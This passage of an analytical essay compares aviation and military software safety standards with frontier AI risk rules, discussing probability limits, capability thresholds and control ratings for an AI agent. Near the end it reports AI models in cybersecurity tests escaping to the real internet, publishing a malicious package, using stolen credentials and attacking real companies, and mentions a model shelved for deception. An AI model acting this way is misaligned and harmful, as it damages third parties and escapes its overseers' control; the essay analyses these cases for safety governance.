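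Daniels and Tudor answer critics of aviation certification by arguing that nearly 30 years of service experience have shown that meeting the DO-178 objectives is sufficient for software. They accept that requirements are still the main weakness and want developers to put their effort there. Their claim therefore covers only whether code matches its requirements, and the service record supports this claim much better than it supports a claim that the software is safe.

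Another reply is that evidence about process and evidence about the product overlap. The standard requires an MC/DC report as a step in a process, but the report describes what happened when testers ran the actual program, so it is also evidence about the product. The military standard's code analysis examines the product too. A reviewer who reads the results, and not just the record that someone completed the task, gets much of what McDermid wants.

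Product evidence is also difficult to use, because someone must judge whether the safety argument is good. Graydon and Holloway report a proposal to investigate whether safety assessors have the skills and education to evaluate the safety arguments that some standards require. Checking that a developer completed 71 objectives is easier than finding a flaw in a novel argument. An assessor can also use a standard to press for a safer design by refusing to approve a system until its developers adopt one, even if some of the standard's objectives are ineffective.

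Military projects show the consequences of weak evidence under either approach. *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems* (Reinhardt, 2013) reviewed past Australian Defence Force aviation projects and found that weak assurance contributed to delays, certification difficulties and risks that officials had to retain. These retained risks resemble those that programs record under Table VI.

### Trying to test the standards

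Graydon and Holloway object that engineers accept software because it conforms to a standard, without knowing whether the standard works. They call this an unplanned experiment, since nobody collects the data needed to learn the result. In May 2014, they held a workshop on how researchers could better test whether standards work.

People mean different things when they call a standard effective, which makes it harder to check whether required rigor reduces failures. They may mean that it limits the uncertainty about a safety claim, prevents particular known mistakes, keeps incompetent developers out, or gives certifiers leverage. Several participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. If so, a study of excellent teams would find little benefit from a standard that mainly affects weak ones.

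Data are also hard to get, because companies hold the defect records and fear that competitors or litigants might use them. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary anonymize the records before passing them to researchers. Severe accidents are too rare for useful comparisons between standards, and experiments usually have to rely on students, or on professionals with only a few hours to spare.

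Daniels proposed an experiment that does not rely on company records. One team would verify existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. A second team would verify the same software to level C, then do the extra work for B and then A, and the researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. This would show whether meeting each additional set of objectives uncovers any defects, but not how often the remaining defects cause failures. The standard might also work differently on software whose developers had followed it from the start.

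McDermid considers it infeasible to link standards to accident rates. He would instead test whether each higher level of a standard reduces uncertainty more, as it should in a sound standard, first by expert review, then in experiments with students, then with company data. He suspects that some standards would fail even the expert review, and names a European railway software standard as an example. Expert review requires few resources, but it depends on experts' opinions about the value of the tasks, which is what is in doubt.

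Individual techniques are easier to test than whole standards. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial in which researchers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six automotive software functions. Three people searched for them independently, one by ordinary review and two with different analysis tools. A tool based on formal methods, made by Tudor's company, took 60 to 80% less time and found an error that nobody had planted. But all three methods found all 48 planted errors, so the trial is better evidence about speed than about safety.

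Daniels reports that most Microsoft Windows crashes came from faulty device drivers written by other companies, and that Microsoft greatly reduced these crashes by using a tool that checks drivers with formal methods. He gives no figures, but evidence of this kind, where a specific technique is followed by fewer of the failures it targets, would help show whether required rigor reduces failures.

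### When the rating is too low

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Daniels and Tudor count both among the accidents in which software worked as specified. The MCAS requirements themselves led to full nose-down trim after the sensor failed.

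In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" long before the crashes. That is two categories below catastrophic and corresponds to level C in DO-178C. The rating assumed that pilots would notice the tail moving and correct it promptly. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude readings that the same failure would produce.

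In their final report of October 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators added that MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. During development, Boeing also raised the limit on each movement of the tail from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The investigators found that the simulator tests never included a movement of the full 2.5 degrees, and that repeated activations should have led Boeing to reconsider the effects of a failure.

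The rating mattered because US rules for airliners don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition. If Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic, it could not have let one sensor trigger the function. Boeing rated it "major", so that rule did not apply, and the function received less analysis than it would have with a catastrophic rating.

More rigorous software work alone would not have prevented the crashes. Meeting all 71 objectives of level A would have given Boeing's programmers stronger evidence that the code matched its requirements. The higher rating would have helped by forcing engineers to reexamine the system's design, including its dependence on one sensor.

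Boeing rated the severity lower because it expected the pilots to respond, but analysts using MIL-STD-882E rate severity without counting safeguards. An uncorrected MCAS activation could destroy the aircraft, so its severity would be category 1. The pilots' ability to step in would count toward the control category, which would be 2 at best. The matrix gives index 1 for both control categories 1 and 2, so the analysts would have to ask what the software does when its sensor data are wrong.

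That procedure is safer only if analysts apply it honestly. The standard requires them to consider the worst *credible* outcome, and an analyst who believes trained pilots always recover could argue that a crash is not credible. The military matrix would then give a lower index, and a program could finish every task on the shorter list with no gap to record under Table VI.

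## Choosing between probability limits and evidence requirements for frontier AI

MIL-STD-882E bases the amount of evidence it requires on how bad a mishap could be and how much control the software has. Rules for frontier AI mostly base it on what a model can do, and hardly any of them limit the probability of a disaster. Some researchers want such limits, while others think any figure would be a guess.

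### What the rules demand in late 2026

Capability thresholds are levels of AI ability at which a developer's policy or a rule requires added safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, organizes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) around four of them. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It crosses the second if it could replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to invent new weapons. The third threshold concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns models that automate research, above all AI research.

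These thresholds describe an ability together with the harm it could lead to. None gives a probability of harm, and they instead use words such as "plausible" and "significantly". The number in the research threshold measures the speed of progress. Anthropic counts that threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without much help from AI, and if automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two years of such progress in one year would bring an 81-fold gain.

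Even a numerical trigger left room for dispute. METR, an independent evaluator with access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. A day later, it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

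When a model crosses a capability threshold, Anthropic recommends an argument about its risk rather than a probability figure. For the lower weapons threshold, the developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. The standard for the argument rises as models become more capable. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic wants analysts to consider carefully whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. This approach resembles the level of rigor in MIL-STD-882E, but without a list of required tasks. Anthropic used to list the controls that future models would need, but stopped because it found the lists "overly rigid".

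Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make these arguments but doesn't promise to meet the standard unilaterally. It does promise to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering test results, safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must show nearly the full text to a reviewer with no financial interest in the company, who then publishes an opinion.

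OpenAI uses both severity and capability. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. The evidence for the release decision comes in two reports, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach and published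 a second one to explain how it meets new laws.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also uses capability as the trigger. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of DeepMind's rules in September 2025 and was updated in April 2026. The thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. DeepMind relies on safety cases for evidence and matches some thresholds to levels of security against model theft. It also has exploratory thresholds for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, but the September version set no standard of acceptable risk for them.

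The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter gives probability a larger role than the companies do. For each systemic risk, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, normally by comparing the model with risk tiers that it defines mainly by capability. The developer sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

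Computing power is a crude trigger for demanding evidence because it doesn't show which harms a model could cause. But a developer knows the figure before anyone tests the model, just as military analysts know the severity of a mishap before they examine the software. A capability threshold works only if the tests detect the capability. If a test is weak or a model deliberately performs badly, the threshold won't trigger the demand for evidence. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that confidently ruling out its research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already decided not to rely on those assessments alone. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

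### How companies scored on stating a limit

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. One group of criteria covered whether a company had set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. On those criteria, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and the rest below 10%.

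No company stated a risk tolerance that combined severity with probability. Meta scored 10% on that criterion for hoping to quantify risks and benefits, and OpenAI and Magic scored 10% for defining severe harm partly in numbers. xAI gave a severity threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no probability. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as a 1% limit on the success rate of attempts to get around them.

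These scores rate companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. The evaluators also assumed that a good framework states its tolerance as a probability and a severity, an idea they took from an earlier proposal that one of them had led. The low scores therefore show that companies don't set such limits, but not whether they should. The evaluation predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which still contains no probability limit.

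Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating an explicit risk tolerance. First, a company that doesn't state one still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily examine that choice. Second, a stated tolerance makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards. But a specific promise about safeguards can also do this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes how Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 narrowed that commitment in February 2026, and anyone could see the change by comparing the two texts, although neither had a probability limit.

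Companies have a reason to keep their risk limits vague. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and a court could more easily find a violation of a probability limit of "no more than one in 10,000" than of a commitment to keep risk "acceptable". Lawmakers who want numerical limits will probably have to require them.

### A release stopped by test results

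OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

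According to these accounts, OpenAI gave up a planned release because of test evidence. Testers can give a model a thousand tasks and count how often it deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was able to apply a standard for that behavior without knowing how often a deceptive model would cause a catastrophe. A regulator could also set such a standard now.

OpenAI's decision is a weaker precedent for letting companies set their own standards. OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have held to the standard if the shortfall had been smaller and a rival had been about to overtake it.

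A failed test also justifies stopping more strongly than a passed test justifies proceeding. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that many frontier AI safety cases treat a model as safe because its developer found no problems at the end of development. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash when tested. They want a safety case to begin before training, include choices such as what data to train on, and continue until the developer retires the system. A rule that required only good test results would miss most of this evidence.

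### What a probability limit would add

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

Comparing risk with benefit, as Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to do, can depend on the probability of an accident. Imagine a model that would save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research but might cause an accident killing 10 million people. If the chance of the accident is one in 1,000 a year, the expected deaths equal the lives saved. At one in 10,000, the benefit is ten times larger than the harm, and at one in 100, the harm is ten times larger than the benefit. Someone could call all three chances "unlikely". But a number helps only if somebody can tell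 one in 100 from one in 10,000. For an accident without precedent, perhaps nobody can, and writing down "one in 1,000" would hide that uncertainty.

A regulator can also add up risks that are expressed as probabilities. If ten developers each run a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% a year and 9.5% over ten years, even though each developer could honestly describe its own risk as low. Completed rigor tasks for ten software functions can't be added up this way, because the software criticality index doesn't measure an amount of risk. A total of the ten developers' estimates would be accurate only if they used similar methods and their disasters had separate causes, but even a rough total would give a regulator an idea of the combined risk, which no single company's report can show.

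The same difficulty arises inside a single assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the claim that severe misalignment that is present throughout a model's behavior but unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of these particular models, and tests of their alignment. They describe the danger as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and a reader starts at even odds. If the four lines of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

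0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

If the four lines of evidence are independent, the probability is just under 2%, which most people would call very unlikely. If they repeat one another completely, it stays at about 20%. To judge the step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely", a reader has to know how much the evidence overlaps. Using numbers makes that question hard to avoid but doesn't answer it. Knight and Leveson's programmers also seemed independent, but running their programs on the same inputs showed that the failures were correlated.

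The third use is deciding when to stop. With a limit of one in 10,000, a developer stops when its estimate exceeds that limit. An evidence requirement can also stop a release, because the developer has to finish the work first. Under MIL-STD-882E, however, an official may accept any level of risk from unfinished work. A rule for AI could remove that option for the most severe harms without using probabilities.

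Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay in two main situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Anthropic's stated reason for these conditions is that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same reasoning would weaken the case for a probability limit adopted by only one company. It supports applying a probability limit or an evidence requirement to every frontier developer. Anthropic itself favors industry-wide rules, with outside bodies deciding whether each developer's argument is good enough.

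### Where the numbers would come from

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models for estimating the risk of specific cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes four quantities: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and the damage per success. Human experts and language models acting as experts based their estimates on an AI system's scores on hacking tests, and a simulation combined the estimates.

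Some invented figures show the principle. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack twice a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $10 million in damage per success. The expected damage is

100 × 2 × 0.05 × $10 million = $100 million a year

If a new AI model brings in 50 more groups and raises the success rate to 8%, annual damage rises by $140 million to $240 million. A regulator could compare that increase with the cost of a safeguard, and could see that the higher success rate contributes more to it than the additional groups.

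Errors multiply too, so if all four estimates are three times too high, the result is 81 times too high. Errors in different directions partly cancel. If the four errors are independent and each estimate is typically off by a factor of three, the result is typically off by a factor of about nine. An error of that size may be tolerable for ranking safeguards, but not for checking a limit that the estimate only just meets. Cyberattacks are also a favorable case, because companies suffer them constantly and investigators can compare predictions with what happens. No comparable record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks.

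*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts from a method that engineers developed for nuclear power stations. Analysts list the events that could begin an accident, trace what happens if each safeguard works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path. The adapted method asks assessors to search systematically for ways an AI system could cause harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and record their evidence and assumptions. One objection is that an attacker or a misaligned model, unlike a failing pump, might look for the weakest path through the safeguards, in which case multiplying average failure rates would understate the risk. Defenders of the method can reply that a diagram of the paths is useful even if the final figure is poor, since it shows which safeguards would have to fail before a disaster and which assumptions matter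 most.

Under the certificate Levy and Perl propose, a public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs for which it must hold. Engineers would then test the system, without needing access to its internals, and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. This division of labor is the best part of the proposal because how much risk the public should bear is a political decision, and AI developers currently make that decision themselves while also interpreting their own tests.

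In the testing method, analysts make many small random changes to an input and record how confident the system becomes in its most plausible wrong answer. If those confidence scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the analysts can calculate how often the system would choose the wrong answer. They repeat this for many inputs and average the results. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough to check exactly, the method's answers were within 1% of the true ones and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours.

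Averaging over inputs adds an error, which Levy and Perl limit with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. To know the average to within an error t with 95% confidence, the number of inputs needed is

n = ln(40) / (2t²)

Estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 test inputs, and to within 0.1 points takes 1.84 million. Other statistical methods need fewer inputs when failures are rare, but all of them are subject to the testing limits that apply to any software.

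Levy and Perl's certificate also covers only accidental failures, not deliberate attacks, and they acknowledge that confidence scores don't always follow the required distribution. Their proposal suits their own example, a car's emergency braking, but it can't limit the chance that someone will persuade a model to help with a weapon. They also report a result that is a problem for evidence requirements. Small changes in wording that kept the same meaning made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. A rule that counted passed tests could therefore approve a model that would have failed the same tests if the testers had worded them differently.

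### Whether anyone can check the estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters can't count past cases, as insurers do, because no past event is similar enough. They can't calculate the probability from theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, because nobody has a comparable theory of AI. They can only rely on personal judgment, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on events this rare.

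The forecasts differ as much as one would expect from this argument. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated for months without agreeing.

One reply is that a release decision can rest on narrower questions than the probability of extinction by 2100. It might depend on whether a model makes one step of one kind of attack easier for a beginner, which researchers can test with volunteers. But a limit on the probability of harm would also require an estimate of how many people want to carry out such an attack and how many would try, which these tests can't provide. This reply therefore works for a limit on how much help a model gives, which is close to a capability threshold, but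 less well for a limit on deaths.

Rules without numbers also depend on judgment. An analyst using the military standard must decide which outcomes are credible, and Boeing rated the hazard from MCAS too low because it misjudged how pilots would respond. But the need for judgment in these rules doesn't make probability estimates more accurate. An official may also mistake an estimate such as "3 in 100,000" for a measurement, but would recognize "catastrophic" as a judgment.

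Rules based on capability thresholds can also contain unreliable numbers, even when those numbers describe the model instead of predicting the future. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a sixfold safety margin in computing power between the tested model and a dangerous one. The second version, thirteen months later, removed the figure because the science of testing could not support a precise margin.

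A frontier AI rule that abandoned probability altogether would depart from the usual definition of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the international guide for writing safety standards defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The paper also finds little stable scientific consensus on frontier AI and warns that emerging practices may undermine established risk management. A rule that followed the military standard would conflict less with established practice, because the standard still rates the probability of the mishap as a whole.

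### Harms that nobody has listed

An estimate of total risk is a sum over possible disasters, so it requires a list of them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can write a complete list for frontier AI. When regulators assess a new drug, they already know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it. Frontier AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. People also tend to assume that the worst disaster so far is the worst that can happen.

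A model can appear to meet a probability limit that it actually exceeds, because an assessor may overlook a way it could cause a disaster. Suppose an assessor lists 50 ways and correctly calculates that their combined chance is one in 100,000 a year. If an unlisted way has a chance of one in 1,000 a year, the estimated total risk is about a hundred times too low.

An evidence requirement that starts from a list of hazards also misses unlisted hazards. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and nearly all scored zero on this measure. But some evidence is useful against unlisted harms, such as evidence that the developer would notice unusual behavior, that a model can't copy itself out of the company's computers, and that staff can shut it down within minutes. Starting from the system's functions instead of its known hazards,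 as the military procedure does, helps in a similar way.

Carpenter and colleagues still want estimates. They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible AI disasters and that an independent group of insurance underwriters estimate each story's probability and cost. An agency would combine the estimates, update them as real events occur, publish the result and commission the next story. Over many rounds, the combined estimate would cover more disasters that nobody had previously imagined. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to reduce some fears, because a vague threat may look less likely once somebody has to describe how it would happen.

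The proposal is modeled on a US terrorism insurance program that asks insurers to work through hypothetical attacks. In one, a car bomb made with 100 pounds of TNT scatters radioactive cesium over Atlanta from a named street corner. This example gives the proposal only limited support, because the exercise mainly asked insurers how much they would lose if the bomb went off, which they can work out from their policies and a map. It did not show that they can estimate the chance of such an attack. Underwriters would have even less to go on when estimating how likely an AI system is to help someone make a nerve agent.

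### Using estimates without letting them decide

Several proposals would use risk estimates to support a decision without making them the only test. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A company might decide to accept no more than a one in 10,000 annual chance of causing a thousand deaths, estimate how much help with weapons a model would have to give to exceed that limit, and test whether its model can give that much. The uncertain estimate would still affect the outcome, but experts could debate it before they were under pressure from having a finished model and a release date.

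The drawback is that errors in the estimate carry over into the capability threshold, where they are no longer visible. Testers who find a model just below the threshold may report that it passed, without mentioning that the threshold could be wrong by a factor of ten. Capability has also become harder to measure since 2024, as Anthropic's trouble with its research threshold showed.

British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, combines this duty with rough numerical limits. It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, decisions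 depend mainly on the duty to keep reducing the risk.

For frontier AI, such a duty would require an estimate, but often only a rough one. For example, a safeguard might cost a developer $50 million and halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion.

| Yearly chance of disaster without the safeguard | Expected yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million |
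| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $500,000 |

If the law treated a cost of more than ten times the saving as grossly disproportionate, the developer would have to adopt the safeguard whenever the yearly chance was at least one in 100,000. The developer's duty would be the same whether an expert put the chance at one in 200 or one in 5,000. Disagreement among experts would matter only if credible estimates fell on both sides of one in 100,000.

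The duty is less useful for deciding whether to release a model at all, because delay can be the most expensive safeguard and a developer in a race will call its cost disproportionate. Regulators elsewhere also settle many cases by asking whether a company has followed good practice, and frontier AI has few agreed practices. Competitors' commitments can partly fill that gap. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best commitment among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so stronger commitments were evidently practicable for at least one company. Anthropic has accepted a weak version of this idea. It promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, but it does not necessarily promise a delay.

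A regulator could also require more evidence or stop a release when the estimated probability of harm is high, without reducing the evidence required for that severity of harm when the estimate is low. This rule would be similar to but stricter than paragraph 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E, under which a software risk assessment can't rely solely on severity and probability. It takes account of the developer's interest in a low estimate, and it limits the damage when the list of possible disasters is incomplete. The drawback is that some models would go through more analysis than they needed. For harms that people can count, such as bad medical advice, the extra analysis is unnecessary, because a regulator can set a numerical limit, check the failure rate against it and relax the other requirements when the record is good.

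## Writing evidence requirements for a frontier AI system

A regulator who demands evidence in proportion to severity has to specify that evidence. MIL-STD-882E is a useful start because analysts can rate the severity of a potential mishap and the software's degree of control before anyone has examined the software, and those two ratings lead to a list of tasks. The ratings carry over fairly well to frontier AI, but the tasks are harder to adapt because nobody writes a model's behavior line by line.

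Suppose a payments company that moves $2 million an hour for its customers hands its software over to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools and works without a person directing each step. The agent reads the company's code, writes and tests changes, and releases them to the computers that send the payments. What evidence should the company have before the agent's first release?

### Rating the agent's releases

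Analysts start by listing what the agent does, including releasing changes and undoing bad ones. A release can fail in all four ways described in the military guide. The agent might never release an urgent security fix. It might release a change that pays every bill twice, or release new code before the database is ready for it. It might also release a sound change at the busiest hour of the month and overload the system.

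The worst credible result is probably a faulty overnight release that sends money to the wrong accounts. After five hours, the loss reaches $10 million, so the severity is category 1, catastrophic. MIL-STD-882E also counts repair costs, liabilities and known fines toward the loss, so a shorter fault could also reach category 1.

Two of the standard's definitions need adjusting. Its control categories refer to software that controls hardware, but the danger here lies in a database and a bank connection. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written at the Pentagon's AI office and two research organizations, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) note that much of the safety literature does not address risks without direct physical harm. They keep the standard's definition of a mishap but replace its list of injuries and losses with "harm", which they take to include harm to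 society. The standard also limits mishaps to unintentional harm. An agent might redirect payments on purpose, so a rule for AI should cover any harm that the company did not intend, whatever the agent was trying to do.

In the first version of the system, the agent releases each change to every computer at once and has the password to the monitoring software. The engineers don't arrive until eight the next morning, and there is no other planned way to intervene before the money is lost, so the control category is 1 and the software criticality index is 1.

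### Changing the permissions

The company can take away the password and slow the releases. Each change then handles only 1% of payments for its first half hour, while a separate program compares every payment with the customer's order and restores the old code if they differ. A faulty change would misdirect about $10,000 in that time. The control category becomes 2, but the index stays at 1, as it did for the depot vehicle with a single scanner.

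Next, the company lets the agent submit changes but not release them. An engineer must approve each one, and the bank runs its own check of payments against orders. The control category is now 3 and the index is 2.

| What the agent can do | What can stop a mishap | Severity | Control | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release payment code and alter the monitoring | Nothing in time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Release payment code gradually | One independent program | 1 | 2 | 1 |
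| Submit payment code for approval | An engineer, plus two independent checks on every payment | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Comment on code that engineers write and release | The engineers' usual process | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Release changes to the staff canteen's menu page only | Nothing | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Experiment on a sealed copy whose results nobody uses | No connection to real systems | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The canteen agent has as much freedom as the first agent, but it can't reach anything of much value. The company can therefore lower the index by limiting either the agent's control or the value of what it controls.

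As with the vehicle, it is easy to assign category 3 to a function that doesn't qualify. If the bank checks only the recipient, it won't catch a change that pays the right people twice, and the function returns to category 2 and index 1. An engineer who receives 200 changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, so the approval may be only a formality. A second copy of the same model is a poor reviewer, since Ron and colleagues found that even different models tend to fail on the same inputs. Tests that the agent can edit are not independent of it either.

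The vehicle's detection program could fail, but it could not attack the scanner. A capable AI agent might find a way around its permissions, so a control rating that relies on permissions also needs evidence that the agent lacks the ability or the tendency to bypass them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

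The code that the agent writes needs a separate rating. Engineers can analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code of payment software in the usual way, whoever wrote it, and the company then depends less on the agent's judgment as a programmer. This analysis does not cover actions that the agent takes directly, such as using a password, which take effect before anyone can review them.

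### Tests that were not cut off from the internet

The sealed copy in the last row of the table needs no safety tasks, provided that it is actually sealed. In 2026, Anthropic wrongly assumed that a set of tests was sealed.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for models that had reached the internet. It published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. In each test, a model had to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

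In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's programmers to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on the real public registry that supplies most Python software. Registering required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried to get money to pay for a number before it found a free email service that worked. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026.

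In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it identified the company as real. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it could not abort its task.

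On the military scale, an analyst who believed the tests were sealed off from real systems would have put the models in control category 5, with index 5 and no required tasks. But the models could reach real systems during runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time, which puts them in category 1. If the worst credible harm were catastrophic, one network setting would move the index from 5 to 1, the most demanding level. Boeing's rating of the 737 MAX's flight control function also depended on a mistaken belief, about how pilots would respond.

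Checking that the environment was sealed would have taken little effort. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet before the exercises began and monitoring the logs in real time. It also concedes that a test range with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". A task list for AI should therefore require, even at index 5, that someone try to escape the sealed environment from the agent's position before each use.

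In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts and studying the models' internal activity, it had concluded that the incidents showed two forms of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what its models believed based on what they had said.

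### Earlier lists of evidence for AI

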